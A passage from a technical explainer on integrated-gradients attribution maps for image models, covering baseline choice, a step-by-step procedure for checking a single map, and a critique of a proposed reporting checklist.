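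IG is most useful when its baseline matches the question. If a doctor wants to know why a scan got a higher risk score than a healthy one, a healthy scan is a better baseline than a black image. Two papers from 2026 give opposite general advice. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. Cui and Fan defend the zero baseline, arguing that people implicitly describe a picture relative to black and that zero is the natural reference for models too. Their claim about models fails when preprocessing turns zero into grey.

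Cui and Fan are more convincing about the output. Finding an input that produces a chosen reference output is very hard, so they start with the reference input and accept whatever the model returns. The object detector DETR, for instance, returns boxes and class scores even for a black image. If it places the left edge of a box at pixel 40 for the black image and at pixel 100 for the photo, the scores explain the 60-pixel difference, not the position itself.

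### Checking a single map

A reader with one IG map and access to the model can recompute the map with one factor changed at a time. The earlier model of a bright stroke next to a dark gap, $x_1(1 - x_2)$, shows what to look for. Add a third pixel that is bright but that the model ignores, so that the input is (1, 0, 1):

| Map | Stroke | Gap | Ignored pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 |
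| Without the displacement | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| White baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey baseline (0.5) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Black baseline, path cut at 90% of the rise | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomised model, $-0.3x_1 + 0.8x_2 + 0.5x_3$ | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

The stroke scores higher than the gap only with the black baseline. The gap and the ignored pixel both score zero in the original map, but for different reasons. The gap's displacement is zero, so it scores zero in the randomised model too. The ignored pixel gets a nonzero score in the randomised model, so its zero in the original map comes from the trained model.

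For a real image, the procedure is:

1. Get the signed scores from before any clipping or absolute values, and check that they sum to the change in output.
2. Leave out the displacement. The program has already computed the average gradient.
3. Repeat IG from two other baselines, such as a blurred copy and the average colour.
4. Add up the contributions only as far as the point where the output has made 90% of its rise. This reuses the original gradients.
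5. Randomise all the layers, run IG again, and repeat this with several random draws. Compare the maps both with and without signs.

With 200 steps and five random draws, this takes 1,600 gradient computations including the original map. For a region that stands out in the original, the results support these conclusions:

| Recomputed map | If the region still stands out | If it fades |
|---|---|---|
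| Without the displacement | The model responds to the region somewhere along the path | The score relies on the region's distance from the baseline; it may be a real contribution but isn't evidence of high sensitivity |
| Other baselines | The finding holds for several ideas of absence | The claim holds only relative to the original baseline |
| Saturated part removed | The region contributed while the output was rising | The score comes mostly from the flat stretch and is a poor explanation of the output's level |
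| Randomised model | Its prominence is not evidence of what the model learned | The map depends on the learned weights, but could still be noise |

IG maps often look similar after randomisation when they show only absolute values, so the signed comparison matters most in the last row.

A region that passes all four checks is a good candidate for being important. Ranking it above another region still requires a removal test, preferably with more than one replacement value. Claiming that a specific change to the region would change the prediction requires making that change and running the model.

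The reporting checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026 serves a different purpose. Its ten items are meant to let another researcher reproduce and interpret an attribution:

- the model and the output it explains
- the features, and any processing before display
- the baseline
- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the path and the number of steps
- the axioms that hold
- the numerical error and random seeds
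- the result of a randomisation test
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- the known failure modes that apply

They describe it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. Their example uses integrated gradients (IG) to explain a ResNet-50 logit, with a blurred baseline, 200 steps and an integration error below 1%. The reported insertion score is 0.74, the max-sensitivity is 0.18, and the explanation passes a randomisation test.

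The example meets the checklist even though it uses only one baseline and includes no map recomputed without the displacement or the saturated part. It also doesn't name the similarity measure used in the randomisation test it passed, although IG's result depends on that measure. An author could therefore complete all ten items for a map whose main region vanishes under another baseline. But the recomputations need the information that the checklist requires, so someone who has only a published heat map, without the model, the baseline and the chosen output, can't do any of them.
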